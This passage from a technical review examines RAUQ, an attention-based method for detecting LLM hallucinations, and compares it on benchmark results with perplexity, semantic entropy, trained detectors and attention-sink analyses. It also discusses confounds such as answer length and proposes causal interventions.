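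Translation offers the best evidence that the attention level adds something. Translations can run to 107 tokens, so the length penalty varies much less than in short answers. The raw weight has a PRR of 0.394 on WMT14 and 0.509 on WMT19. Subtracting the running average lowers the first to 0.345, about the same as perplexity (0.344), and the second to 0.440, most of the way down to perplexity's 0.416. A poor estimate of the usual level is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because a long translation has plenty of earlier weights to average. The raw weight seems to do better because attention is lower throughout a poor translation.

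### The cost of reading attention weights

RAUQ's own arithmetic added only about 0.01 seconds to the average answer on an Nvidia H100, far less than the normal variation in time between answers. Obtaining the attention weights may add more time, because the fastest ways of computing attention don't normally return them.

Basic attention code writes out the whole matrix of weights, then uses it to combine the value vectors. Hugging Face's documentation page *Attention backends* describes this as a bottleneck. Optimised programs such as FlashAttention work through the matrix in small blocks in fast memory and keep only the final result. They perform the same computation, but they leave no finished matrix for a detector to read.

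PyTorch's usual fast attention routine is SDPA. When a user asks for the attention weights, the library issues a warning and switches to the slower basic code, according to a note in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*. FlashAttention has an option to return the weights, but Context7's *flash attention*, a digest of the FlashAttention documentation, describes it as a testing tool and warns that the scaling may be inaccurate. Inaccurate scaling would make the weights unsuitable for a detector that depends on their absolute level.

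The overhead of less than 1% therefore applies to someone who already runs the model with basic attention. A company that uses a fast routine would also lose that speed, and the loss grows with prompt length. Memory can be a harder limit. A 10,000-token prompt has 100 million entries in each head's attention matrix. Storing these for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B at two bytes each would take about 205 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on the H100 used in the experiments.

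This is an obstacle of software rather than principle, since RAUQ ignores the weights within the prompt and needs just one weight per head for each answer token. The softmax formula gives that weight as

a(i, i−1) = exp[s(i, i−1) − z(i)]

where z(i) is the logarithm of the softmax denominator at position i. FlashAttention can return z(i), so a program would only have to compute one more dot product per head, or 416 for each token in the 13 layers that RAUQ uses. A version built this way could plausibly keep the overhead very low. The LM-Polygraph code takes the simpler route of requesting the complete attention weights and extracting the ones it needs.

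### Confident mistakes

Vazhentsev and colleagues first observed the drop on TruthfulQA, but adding attention helps little there. RAUQ has a lower PRR than the perplexity score on three of the four main models, with 0.364 against 0.377 on Llama, 0.110 against 0.209 on Falcon and −0.020 against 0.156 on Qwen. The negative PRR on Qwen means that discarding the answers RAUQ rates most uncertain works slightly worse than discarding answers at random. RAUQ scores higher only on Gemma, with 0.257 against 0.240.

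The selected heads' attention on its own has a PRR of −0.025 on TruthfulQA with Llama. It therefore does not provide a usable ranking of individual answers, even though the same researchers found a clear difference in average attention between correct and incorrect answers from the same model and dataset. Part of the explanation may be that they compared only answers with AlignScores above 0.9 and below 0.1, while PRR covers all 817 answers. The modified Attention Score also averages logarithms, which gives very low weights a large influence, and it may draw on other layers.

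They also checked by hand the 20 Llama answers with the highest RAUQ uncertainty scores and the 20 with the lowest. Of the 20 highest-scoring answers, 19 were wrong, 12 through factual errors and 7 through faulty reasoning. Of the 20 lowest-scoring, 10 were wrong, 7 through factual errors and 3 through faulty reasoning. A high score is therefore a good warning of an error on this dataset, but a low score gives little assurance that an answer is correct. How little depends on the error rate over all 817 answers, and if about half are wrong, the lowest-scoring answers are no more reliable than a random selection.

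With only 20 answers, the true error rate among the lowest scores could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test, because its questions tend to elicit common misconceptions.

Attention didn't expose the ten errors among the lowest scores. RAUQ takes the highest score across its layers, so an answer scores low only if every layer gives it a low score. Unless the ten answers were very short, the selected heads in all 13 layers must have kept fairly high attention weights while the model repeated something false.

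## Tests on other kinds of error and against other detectors

RAUQ does poorly on common misconceptions, but a model may also make errors because it never learned a fact, misread a passage in the prompt, or made a mistake in a calculation. Vazhentsev and colleagues publish separate results for each dataset, which allow a rough comparison. The table averages PRR over their four main models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy and semantic density are detectors that need several sampled answers to each question.

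| Question set | RAUQ | Perplexity score | Semantic entropy | Semantic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.178 | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.304 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.609 | 0.607 | 0.538 | 0.612 |
| MedQUAD (medicine) | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.069 | 0.154 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.285 | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.379 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 0.352 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.269 |

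RAUQ and the perplexity score perform almost equally well on general knowledge and on questions about a passage. RAUQ is slightly better on arithmetic and slightly worse on medicine with all four models. Semantic density does much better than either on misconceptions and on questions about a passage. None of the four methods is best on every kind of question, so a method's average over many datasets depends heavily on which kinds of error those datasets contain.

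But these datasets weren't designed to separate kinds of error. A wrong CoQA answer may contradict the passage or add something from the model's own knowledge. Hajji and colleagues instead chose benchmarks that each target one of these kinds.

### Missing knowledge and contradicted text

Their main sampling-based comparison is semantic entropy. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, or the share of their probability, the score is

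−Σ P(C) · log P(C)

Suppose a model answers the same question about the history of a nonexistent bookshop ten times. If its answers fall into groups of four, three, two and one, the semantic entropy is 1.28. If all ten agree, it is 0. A model with nothing to recall tends to invent a different answer each time, which semantic entropy detects. But if a document gives two founding dates for a company and the model reports the first one every time, semantic entropy is 0 and misses the contradiction.

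Hajji and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo, Falcon 10B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B. For each question, they generated one nearly deterministic answer from each model, which they graded and used for the single-pass detectors. They also generated ten further answers with more randomness for the sampling methods.

For errors of world knowledge, they used two parts of *HalluLens*. One asks precise questions based on Wikipedia, and the other asks about things that don't exist. In the second part, people marked an answer as correct if the model admitted that it didn't know the thing in question. For errors against the supplied text, they used three sets:

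- questions from SQuAD v2 that the accompanying passage doesn't answer
- a part of the FaithEval benchmark in which the passage contradicts real-world facts and the model should follow the passage
- another part of FaithEval, called "inconsistent", in which the passage contradicts itself and the question has no valid answer

Semantic entropy was the best detector on the two *HalluLens* sets. On the three sets with supplied text, it did poorly, and the best results came from versions of RAUQ that replace attention to the previous token with average attention to the prompt or to all earlier tokens. The difference was especially large for Qwen on the inconsistent part of FaithEval:

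| Detector | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 | 0.003 |
| Perplexity score | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| RAUQ, previous token, one head | 0.709 | 0.412 |
| RAUQ, previous token, all heads averaged | 0.696 | 0.392 |
| RAUQ, prompt, one head | 0.722 | 0.437 |
| RAUQ, prompt, all heads averaged | 0.703 | 0.404 |

Probability and disagreement between samples don't separate wrong answers from right ones on this set, while every version of RAUQ gives a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 70% of the time. Hajji and colleagues report that RAUQ's largest gains came on this set and on the unanswerable SQuAD questions.

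The results for Mistral 7B are less favourable. Its answers to the unanswerable SQuAD questions had a mean AlignScore of 0.27, compared with 0.86 for the answerable ones. The RAUQ scores, averaged here over all heads, were also higher for the unanswerable questions, though not as high as for questions about things that don't exist. Within the unanswerable set, the score was much less useful for separating right from wrong answers, so it was a more reliable sign of a difficult question than of a false answer.

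The weak results for semantic entropy may partly reflect how answers with the same meaning are identified and grouped. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) replaces this step with a new way of comparing answers, which raised semantic entropy's mean AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. Better grouping can't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, but it could narrow RAUQ's lead in other cases.

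### Attention to the prompt or length of the answer?

Hajji and colleagues' intuition is that the prompt version works because a model that pays little attention to the passage is probably relying on its own assumptions. Its success may instead come from prompt length, judging by the formula. A head's weights on the prompt add up to at most 1, and this version divides their sum by the number of prompt tokens. With a 200-token prompt, the result can't exceed 0.005.

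In RAUQ's recursive formula with α at 0.2, an attention weight of 0.005 adds at most 0.004 to the second token's confidence and about 0.001 to that of each later token. A token's own probability adds up to 0.2, so attention has almost no effect on a token's confidence unless the token is very improbable. The RAUQ score is then roughly the perplexity score plus the length penalty described earlier, log(1/α) · (N − 1)/N for an answer of N tokens.

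The perplexity score alone is at chance on the inconsistent set, so most of the prompt version's AUROC of 0.722 would have to come from length. That could happen if Qwen tends to write longer responses when it invents an answer than when it points out the contradiction.

Hajji and colleagues note that the attention values are generally low, which they say is why averaging over the prompt and averaging over all earlier tokens produce nearly identical results. The length explanation fits less well with the 0.02 difference in AUROC between taking the weight from one head and taking it from all of them, because that choice should hardly matter when the weights are so small. A different α for each version would explain the difference, because α determines how much length counts. The factor log(1/α) is 2.30 at an α of 0.1 and only 0.11 at 0.9.

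The prompt version is close to RAUQ with every attention weight set to zero, so it resembles the missing control with a constant weight. It did slightly better on this set than RAUQ with real previous-token weights. The AUROC of 0.709 is therefore no evidence that the drop in attention helps to detect contradictions in a passage. Reporting the AUROC of answer length alone would show how much of the result attention could account for.

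### One head or all heads

Hajji and colleagues also combined all their datasets and calculated one AUROC per model. The second column below shows the original RAUQ. The third averages previous-token attention over all heads in a layer, and the fourth averages over all heads and all earlier tokens, including the prompt.

| Model | RAUQ, one head | RAUQ, all heads | All heads, all earlier tokens | Perplexity score | Semantic entropy |
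|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.758 | 0.771 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.759 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| Falcon 10B | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.756 | 0.768 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.676 | 0.746 |

Averaging over all heads raises the AUROC slightly for five models and lowers it slightly for Gemma. Attention rollout, a more elaborate method, multiplies the averaged attention matrices layer by layer to estimate how information travels through the whole model. Its AUROC is within 0.002 of that of simple averaging on every model.

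These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that selecting heads is essential. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging attention over the heads in a layer nearly erased the difference between right and wrong answers, so a detector that uses the average should do worse. Perhaps head selection makes little difference here because the attention term itself has little effect. The fourth column suggests this explanation, which is simpler than supposing that the other heads also carry the signal. Averaging over all earlier tokens makes the attention weight tiny, yet the result stays within 0.008 of the original RAUQ on every model. Averaging over heads also shrinks the attention term, because most heads give the previous token little weight.

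RAUQ's clear lead over perplexity on most models could then come largely from the length term. Length would be particularly useful in this test because the combined data mixes short factual answers with longer accounts of things that don't exist.

Combining datasets can also inflate a detector's AUROC. Suppose a detector scores every answer in a difficult dataset higher than every answer in an easy one but ranks answers at random within each. If each dataset has 100 answers, with 90 wrong in the difficult one and 10 wrong in the easy one, the detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the combined data and 0.50 on either dataset alone. Mistral 7B shows this kind of pattern, with low scores for answerable questions and high scores for nonexistent things. Hajji and colleagues combined the data to keep small benchmarks from having too much influence, which is reasonable, but finding wrong answers within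 one application requires the separate results.

RAUQ's α was chosen from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9 by taking the one with the highest AUROC on HalluLens, SQuAD v2 and FaithEval, the same datasets then used for evaluation. This gave RAUQ an advantage over perplexity and semantic entropy, which had no comparable setting to tune. The advantage is probably small, because there were only nine values and a large amount of data, but the differences between the versions of RAUQ are also small. RAUQ beats semantic entropy on five of the six models by AUROC but on only three by PRR.

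### Trained detectors

RAUQ needs no examples of right and wrong answers. Detectors trained on such examples can use attention more flexibly, because training can determine which heads matter and whether a high or low weight suggests an error.

Lookback Lens is based on the idea that a model pays less attention to its prompt when it hallucinates. For each head, it calculates the average attention weight per prompt token and per token of the answer so far, then divides the prompt average by the sum of the two averages. If a head gives a total weight of 0.6 to a 200-token prompt and 0.4 to ten answer tokens, the averages are 0.003 and 0.04, and the ratio is 0.003 / 0.043, or about 0.07. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so this produces 1,024 ratios per token. A linear classifier multiplies each ratio by a learned factor and adds up the results to predict hallucination. Because the ratio uses averages,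 it falls as the prompt gets longer if the total weights stay the same.

TAD (Trainable Attention-Based Dependency) is closer to RAUQ. It uses attention to estimate how strongly a token depends on earlier ones and carries uncertainty forward from token to token. The main difference is that TAD learns this relationship from labelled answers, while RAUQ uses a fixed formula. Several researchers worked on both methods. UHead and the detector that marks wrong stretches of text, both described earlier, also require training.

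Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with seven trained detectors on ten datasets, using Llama-3.1 8B. In the familiar setting, they trained and tested each detector on the same task. In the unseen setting, they trained it on nine datasets and tested it on the tenth. The table gives the mean PRR for five of the seven detectors, RAUQ and the perplexity score. The perplexity average covers the same ten datasets and comes from the main results.

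| Detector | Input | Familiar task | Unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | Attention and probabilities | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| SATRMD+MSP | Hidden states and sequence probability | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| RAUQ | Attention and probabilities | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Perplexity score | Probabilities | 0.385 | 0.385 |

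With suitable training data, a detector can get considerably more information from attention than RAUQ does. TAD outscores RAUQ by 0.106, more than twice RAUQ's lead over perplexity. Lookback Lens also beats RAUQ on familiar tasks, without using token probabilities.

The order reverses on unseen tasks. When the researchers left the translation dataset out of training, Lookback Lens's score on it fell from 0.613 to −0.018. The other nine datasets contain only questions and summaries, so the training data included no translations. But its score also fell on XSum, from 0.528 to 0.171, when the training data still included two other sets of summaries. TAD's score fell from 0.444 to −0.101 on the news summaries of CNN/DailyMail.

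One possible reason is that the training data mixes tasks with very different error rates. A detector can then reduce its training error by recognising the task, much as a detector can do well on combined datasets without ranking the answers within any of them. Recognising the training tasks doesn't help it rank answers to a new task.

The comparison favours fixed formulas over learned ones when the task is new, whether or not the formula uses attention. Perplexity has no training data, so its score is as stable as RAUQ's when the training data changes. It also beats every trained detector on unseen tasks, and the best of those detectors, SATRMD+MSP, includes sequence probability as an input. RAUQ's stable score therefore doesn't show that previous-token attention is an especially general signal.

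The comparison comes entirely from the RAUQ paper and covers a single model. The researchers who ran it also helped develop TAD, so they are less likely to have neglected that method. But their test on unseen tasks is demanding, and a detector trained on a wider range of tasks, or on a few examples of the new task, might do better.

*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning for Robust Measure of LLM Prediction Confidence* (2026) tests Lookback Lens on LLaMA2-7B, using classification tasks with one-token answers. Lookback Lens does poorly on these tasks, while the plain probability of the answer is competitive. When the model chooses its first answer token, there is no earlier answer text to attend to, so the division of attention between prompt and answer carries no information. RAUQ has the same limit because its attention term begins at the second token, which makes its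 score identical to the perplexity score on one-token answers.

### Tests by other groups

In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared RAUQ with their own detector on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Three of their four datasets (CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA) supply a text with each question, while TriviaQA requires the model to answer from memory. The table averages their PRR values over the four models. Mean token entropy is the spread of probability at each token, averaged over the tokens. The last column combines it with attention, as Vazhentsev and colleagues do for instruction-tuned models.

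| Dataset | Typical answer (tokens) | Sequence probability | RAUQ | Mean token entropy | RAUQ with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 4 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| SQuAD | 18 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| BabiQA | 3 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Standard RAUQ beats sequence probability in only 3 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, all on SQuAD. Many of the gaps are no larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is 0.01 to 0.03 for most scores and up to 0.07 on BabiQA. But RAUQ scores lower with every model on the other three datasets, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gaps.

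This contradicts the original results less than it seems to. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that sequence probability scored slightly higher than RAUQ on CoQA (0.291 against 0.285) and TriviaQA (0.615 against 0.609), and RAUQ's overall lead came from other datasets. The answers to CoQA and TriviaQA are also very short, so there are few attention weights to measure.

The entropy version is a better test of what attention contributes, because it can be compared directly with mean token entropy, which doesn't use attention. It beats mean token entropy in 11 of the 16 combinations, including all eight on CoQA and SQuAD, but loses with every model on BabiQA. Its average PRR over all 16 is 0.58, compared with 0.56 for mean token entropy. RAUQ's formula therefore adds a little in an outside test too, though the gain could again come partly from how the formula treats length.

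Kim and colleagues' own detector is designed to detect answers that depend on a few particular heads. It switches off about 15% of the heads in one layer, chosen at random, repeats this 40 times and measures how much the model's predictions disagree. The version that discounts disagreement between words of similar meaning has a mean PRR of 0.56 on the three datasets with supplied text, compared with 0.50 for both sequence probability and standard RAUQ. On TriviaQA, it scores 0.70, below sequence probability at 0.74.

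Kim and colleagues had predicted this difference. Heads carry information from the supplied text to the answer, while recalled facts probably depend more on the small networks between the attention layers. The result supports the idea that attention is more informative about misread text than about missing knowledge. But it comes from measuring the effect of interfering with the heads, whereas RAUQ only uses their attention weights and shows no comparable advantage on supplied text.

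In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested RAUQ on models that receive a screenshot and an instruction and reply with the coordinates of a click. An error here is a click outside the intended target rather than a false statement. They compared 27 detectors on all 16 combinations of four open-weight models and four datasets, with RAUQ's α set to 0.5.

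RAUQ was the best attention-based method in 7 of the 16 cases. It did particularly well on UI-TARS-1.5 7B, a model specialised in operating computer programs. Its AUROC for that model was 0.77 to 0.82 on three of the four datasets, which was 0.05 to 0.06 above the best score based on token probabilities. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general model for images and text, RAUQ was 0.02 ahead of that score on one dataset and slightly behind it on two others. Focus, another attention-based method, did better than RAUQ on all four datasets with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

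Methods that use hidden states were the best overall in 13 of the 16 combinations. They were trained on a fifth of the same dataset on which Kumar and colleagues then tested them, so their lead resembles that of trained detectors on familiar tasks. RAUQ's formula can pick up some errors that have nothing to do with factual knowledge, which makes it harder to interpret a high RAUQ score as a specific sign of hallucination.

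The study also examined whether the detectors' rankings held across datasets and models. For a given model, the rankings were fairly similar from one dataset to the next, with an average correlation of 0.79. The correlation between models on a given dataset was 0.69, so someone who wants to use RAUQ on a new model can't rely on published rankings alone. Kumar and colleagues couldn't test RAUQ on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro because their developers don't give users access to the attention weights.

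## Explanations of the drop, and whether it plays a causal role

A fall in attention can accompany a factual error for different reasons. The fall is only a correlate if something else, such as a difficult question, makes both more likely. It is a symptom if the error, or the model state that produces it, lowers the attention weight. It is a cause if the lower weight itself makes the model more likely to write something false. A detector could work equally well in all three cases, so RAUQ's results don't show which explanation is correct. Researchers could test whether the fall is a cause by restoring the normal weight and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, because this would prevent errors only if the fall helps to cause them.

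### General expectations in place of context

Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks the relevant fact relies more on general expectations from its training and less on the immediate context. This explanation assumes that the attention weight on the preceding token measures how much the model uses the immediate context. If the explanation is right, the weight should be low where the model has no relevant fact to recall, and normal where it has learned the answer or the prompt contains it. The comparisons of right and wrong answers on TruthfulQA don't test this prediction, because a wrong answer there may come from a learned misconception instead of a gap in knowledge.

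One of the researchers' own findings fits the explanation poorly. A model that repeats a popular misconception is clearly relying on general expectations, so attention should be low in such answers. But most of the wrong answers with low RAUQ uncertainty were common misbeliefs, and the selected heads probably kept fairly high weights in them. One could reasonably reply that the model has stored the misconception in the same way as a fact and so isn't missing anything, but this changes the explanation. Attention would then depend mainly on whether the model has any stored answer, true or false, and much less on whether it is relying on general expectations.

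The weight also probably does not measure use of context in the relevant sense. In the falcon example, the preceding token is "a". The clues to the right answer are in the question and in whatever the model learned about the portrait, so less attention to "a" does not mean less use of either. The attention might even shift to the question.

A direct test would be to give the model the same question with and without a document containing the answer, and compare the attention weights at the same place in the reply. If the explanation is right, the weight should be higher with the document. Mistral 7B's higher RAUQ scores on unanswerable questions about a passage are some evidence for this, but those scores also depend on token probabilities and answer length.

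### Attention that moves to sinks

Attention sinks offer a more mechanical explanation. A head's attention weights at each position sum to 1, so weight that isn't useful elsewhere goes to a sink. If the earlier tokens contain less useful information for the head when the model is about to make an error, or has just made one, the sink gets more weight and the preceding token gets less. The weight lost from the preceding token should then move to sinks, mainly the marker that begins the text. The TruthfulQA comparison of six preceding tokens is consistent with this, because it leaves most of the lost weight unaccounted for.

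Binkowski and colleagues propose that hallucinations may arise from a breakdown in how information moves through the model, and not only from gaps in its knowledge. They measure sinks by how much attention a token receives. In a text of T tokens, the sink score of token j is the mean of its column in the attention matrix:

[a(j, j) + a(j+1, j) + … + a(T, j)] / (T − j + 1)

Their published formula divides by T − j, which is the number of weights in the column if one counts positions from zero.

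The table below uses the invented text "Henry holds a falcon" again. In the usual case, the attention weight from "falcon" to "a" is 0.76. In the other two cases, 0.50 of that weight moves elsewhere.

| Attention from "falcon" | Weight on "a" | Sink score of "Henry" | Sink score of "a" | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.43 | −1.55 |
| 0.50 moves to "Henry" | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.18 | −1.55 |
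| 0.50 moves to "falcon" itself | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.18 | −1.11 |

The weight on "a" falls equally far whether or not "Henry" receives the attention, but the sink score of "Henry" rises only if it does. One can therefore test the sink explanation with data that RAUQ's experiments already produce, by recording how much weight the beginning-of-text marker gains at the tokens where the preceding token loses weight.

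### What SinkProbe shows

Binkowski and colleagues built a detector called SinkProbe on these scores. It keeps the few highest sink scores from each head, whichever tokens they belong to. A logistic regression trained on labelled answers then combines the scores from all heads to estimate the probability that an answer is a hallucination. With ten scores per head, the regression has 6,720 inputs for Llama-3.2 3B.

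SinkProbe was tested on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of questions and maths problems. GPT-4.1 judged most of the answers against a reference. Each detector was trained on four fifths of a dataset and tested on the remaining fifth, and this was repeated until every fifth had been tested. SinkProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896, and it was the best of seven attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Many of its leads were small. With Llama-3.2 3B on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 0.758 against 0.754 for the next best method, while its own score varied by about 0.016 between test portions. RAUQ was not among the seven methods.

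The token with the highest sink score was almost always in the prompt, and was typically the beginning-of-text marker. Lower-ranked sinks were more often in the answer, and most of them were whitespace, punctuation or formatting rather than content words. When the researchers forced the regression to use as few inputs as it could without losing much accuracy, it kept only 1% to 4% of them, mostly from the middle and final layers.

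Attention to sinks therefore contains information about errors, but the AUROC doesn't show whether sinks receive more attention in wrong answers. The regression can give each head's sink score a positive or negative coefficient, so a high score raises the predicted probability of error for some heads and lowers it for others. The AUROC would be just as high if most of the useful heads attended less to sinks when the model was wrong.

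Text length may also contribute. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token a sink score of 0.29 in a text of ten tokens and 0.05 in a text of a hundred, even though it behaved the same way in both. Strong sinks are less affected, but a trained detector could use the weaker ones to estimate length, and longer answers are often more likely to be wrong. Comparing SinkProbe with a regression trained on length alone would show how much length matters.

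The summary for general readers on Binkowski and colleagues' conference page makes stronger claims than their paper. It describes a disruption in attention "right before a model hallucinates" and a direct link between sinks and falsehoods. But SinkProbe's scores are averages over the finished text, including everything after the first false word, so they can't show that the disruption came first. In the paper, Binkowski and colleagues call sink scores a correlational signal and leave the question of cause to future experiments.

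### The size of the value vectors

The effect of shifting attention to a sink depends on the sink's value vector. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so a head that attends to one adds little to the model's computation. If attention weight moved from the preceding token to such a sink, the head would copy less information about that token and add almost nothing in its place. A sink with a long value vector would also add its own information at every position that attends to it.

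Binkowski and colleagues conclude that SinkProbe relies mainly on the second kind of sink. In each layer, they compared the length of attention outputs in hallucinated and correct answers for tokens that mattered to the detector. On two datasets with Llama-3.2 3B, the difference peaked in the same middle layers where the detector's coefficients were largest, though some layers didn't follow the pattern.

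This is only indirect evidence about value vectors, because the length of a head's output also depends on the attention weights. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two perpendicular value vectors of length 1, its output has a length of 0.71. If it gives one of them all the weight, the output has a length of 1, which is about 40% longer, even though neither value vector has changed. Reporting the lengths of the value vectors themselves, separately for right and wrong answers, would avoid this problem.

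### How far other detectors depend on sinks

Binkowski and colleagues also argue that several earlier attention-based detectors rely on sinks, though their inventors did not intend this. The argument is exact for one detector, which their group published earlier. It treats the text as a network of tokens and uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix formed by subtracting the attention matrix from a diagonal matrix of sink scores. For any attention weights, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, as in an attention matrix, and the one for token j is its sink score minus a(j, j). For "a" in the usual case above, that is 0.43 − 0.10 = 0.33.

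The Attention Score from *LLM-Check* is linked to sinks only because each row of attention weights sums to 1. Strong sinks therefore tend to lower the diagonal weights that the score uses, but not always. In the table, for example, moving attention from "a" to "Henry" raises the sink score of "Henry" but leaves the Attention Score at −1.55.

Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer, is in the same position, and Binkowski and colleagues state that it has no algebraic relation to sink scores. A head can create a strong sink by moving weight from one prompt token to another, which leaves the prompt's total share of attention unchanged. The argument is weaker still for TOHA, a detector that converts each attention weight a into a distance of 1 − a and links the answer's tokens to the prompt by the shortest total route. Sinks create short distances, so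 they are likely, but not guaranteed, to lie on that route.

RAUQ's weight would be linked to sinks in the same way as the Attention Score is. A growing sink leaves less attention for both the preceding token and the current one, so sinks could explain the drop whichever token's weight Vazhentsev and colleagues measured. But a drop doesn't show that a sink grew, since the lost attention could have gone to the question or to another word in the answer.

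### Predictability and kinds of word

The drop may come from the kinds of words involved rather than from error itself. A head's attention can depend on content as well as position, so its weight on the previous token may be lower at certain kinds of words, or at words the model didn't strongly expect. Factual errors tend to fall on names, numbers and other words that are hard to predict. Together, these tendencies would lower the average weight at wrong tokens even if the head's attention didn't depend on whether a word was true.

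None of the studies discussed here tests this hypothesis on previous-token attention. If it is correct, the drop should disappear in the comparison with correct content words described earlier, provided that the correct and wrong words also had similar probabilities. The hypothesis would be false if wrong names still received lower weights than correct names when the model gave both, say, 40% to 50% probability.

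If the attention weight only tracked the token's probability, combining the two should add little to perplexity. In translation, RAUQ, which combines them, does clearly better than perplexity, and answer length probably doesn't explain the difference, so the weight probably carries some information of its own. That information could still be about kinds of word. The confident misconceptions on TruthfulQA, however, fit the probability explanation well, because a familiar falsehood consists of words the model expects.

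### How far attention is from uniform

A study by van Dijk (2026), *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, gives some evidence on kinds of word, though for a different measure. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far a head's attention is from an even spread over all T available tokens:

D = log T − H

H is the entropy of the attention weights. D is 0 when attention is spread evenly and log T when it all goes to one token. D doesn't depend on which token gets which weight, so it would stay the same if a head swapped the 0.76 it usually gives the preceding token with the weight it gives a sink.

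Van Dijk averaged each head's D over the answer and trained a logistic regression on these averages to predict whether the answer was correct. Across three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, about 0.9 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K.

Attention was further from uniform in wrong answers than in right ones, especially among the most extreme values. This fits the idea that attention collects on sinks better than the idea that a model spreads its attention widely when it lacks the relevant fact. But part of the difference could come from length. If a head keeps the same weights on the few tokens it attends to most while the text doubles in length, D rises by log 2, or 0.69. Van Dijk tested answer length as a predictor of correctness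 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2 3B and got an AUROC of 0.36. He treats this as a weak reverse correlation, but it means length would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.64. The full detector reached about 0.86, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Average divergence was higher for named entities than for other content words, and lower for stop words and punctuation, which supports the premise that attention varies with the kind of word. Van Dijk also reports that named entities make up 73% of the words in the most extreme 1%, but they make up 67% of all the words in that analysis (961 of 1,445). The most extreme 1% contains about 15 words, so roughly 11 were named entities, when 10 would be expected by chance.

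The multiple-choice results suggest otherwise. The models had to reply with a single letter, so right and wrong answers consisted of the same kind of token, yet the detector still did very well. That result must have another cause, perhaps how difficult the question is for the model.

Attention within the prompt suggests the same. The divergence computed before the model had written anything predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer alone. This part of the signal can't be a reaction to a wrong word, because the model hadn't written one yet. It may reflect an obscure subject or an ambiguous question, which would make errors more likely and could also lower attention throughout the answer. If RAUQ's weights behave similarly, such a common cause would explain why their general level seems to matter more than a sudden fall.

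### What removing heads from a detector tests

Van Dijk's regression used a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, which leaves a small set of selected heads. The middle third of the layers contained 54% of these heads in Llama-3.2 3B and 46% in Mistral 7B. In Qwen3 4B, the heads were spread almost evenly, with 28% in the early third and 36% in each of the other two. No head with the same layer and number was selected in all three models, which is expected because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary in each newly trained model.

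Leaving out the most important heads had little effect. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2 3B, the AUROC was 0.858 with all heads, 0.853 without the top ten and 0.872 without the top fifty. Van Dijk concludes that many related heads share the signal. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the view that a few special heads detect uncertainty, although his measure differs from RAUQ's.

The experiment removed heads from the detector's inputs, not from the language model, so the model's answers didn't change. The result therefore shows that the other heads contain much the same information, but not what the model would have written without the fifty heads. Van Dijk says that his work establishes no causal relationship.

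### An intervention that would decide

To find out whether the drop causes errors, one would have to undo it while the model is writing. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) contains most of the method. It sets the attention weights on chosen earlier tokens to zero, scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again, and recomputes the head's output. The same can be done in the other direction. To raise a(i, j) from its actual value a to the head's usual value w, one replaces it with w and multiplies every other weight at that position by

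(1 − w) / (1 − a)

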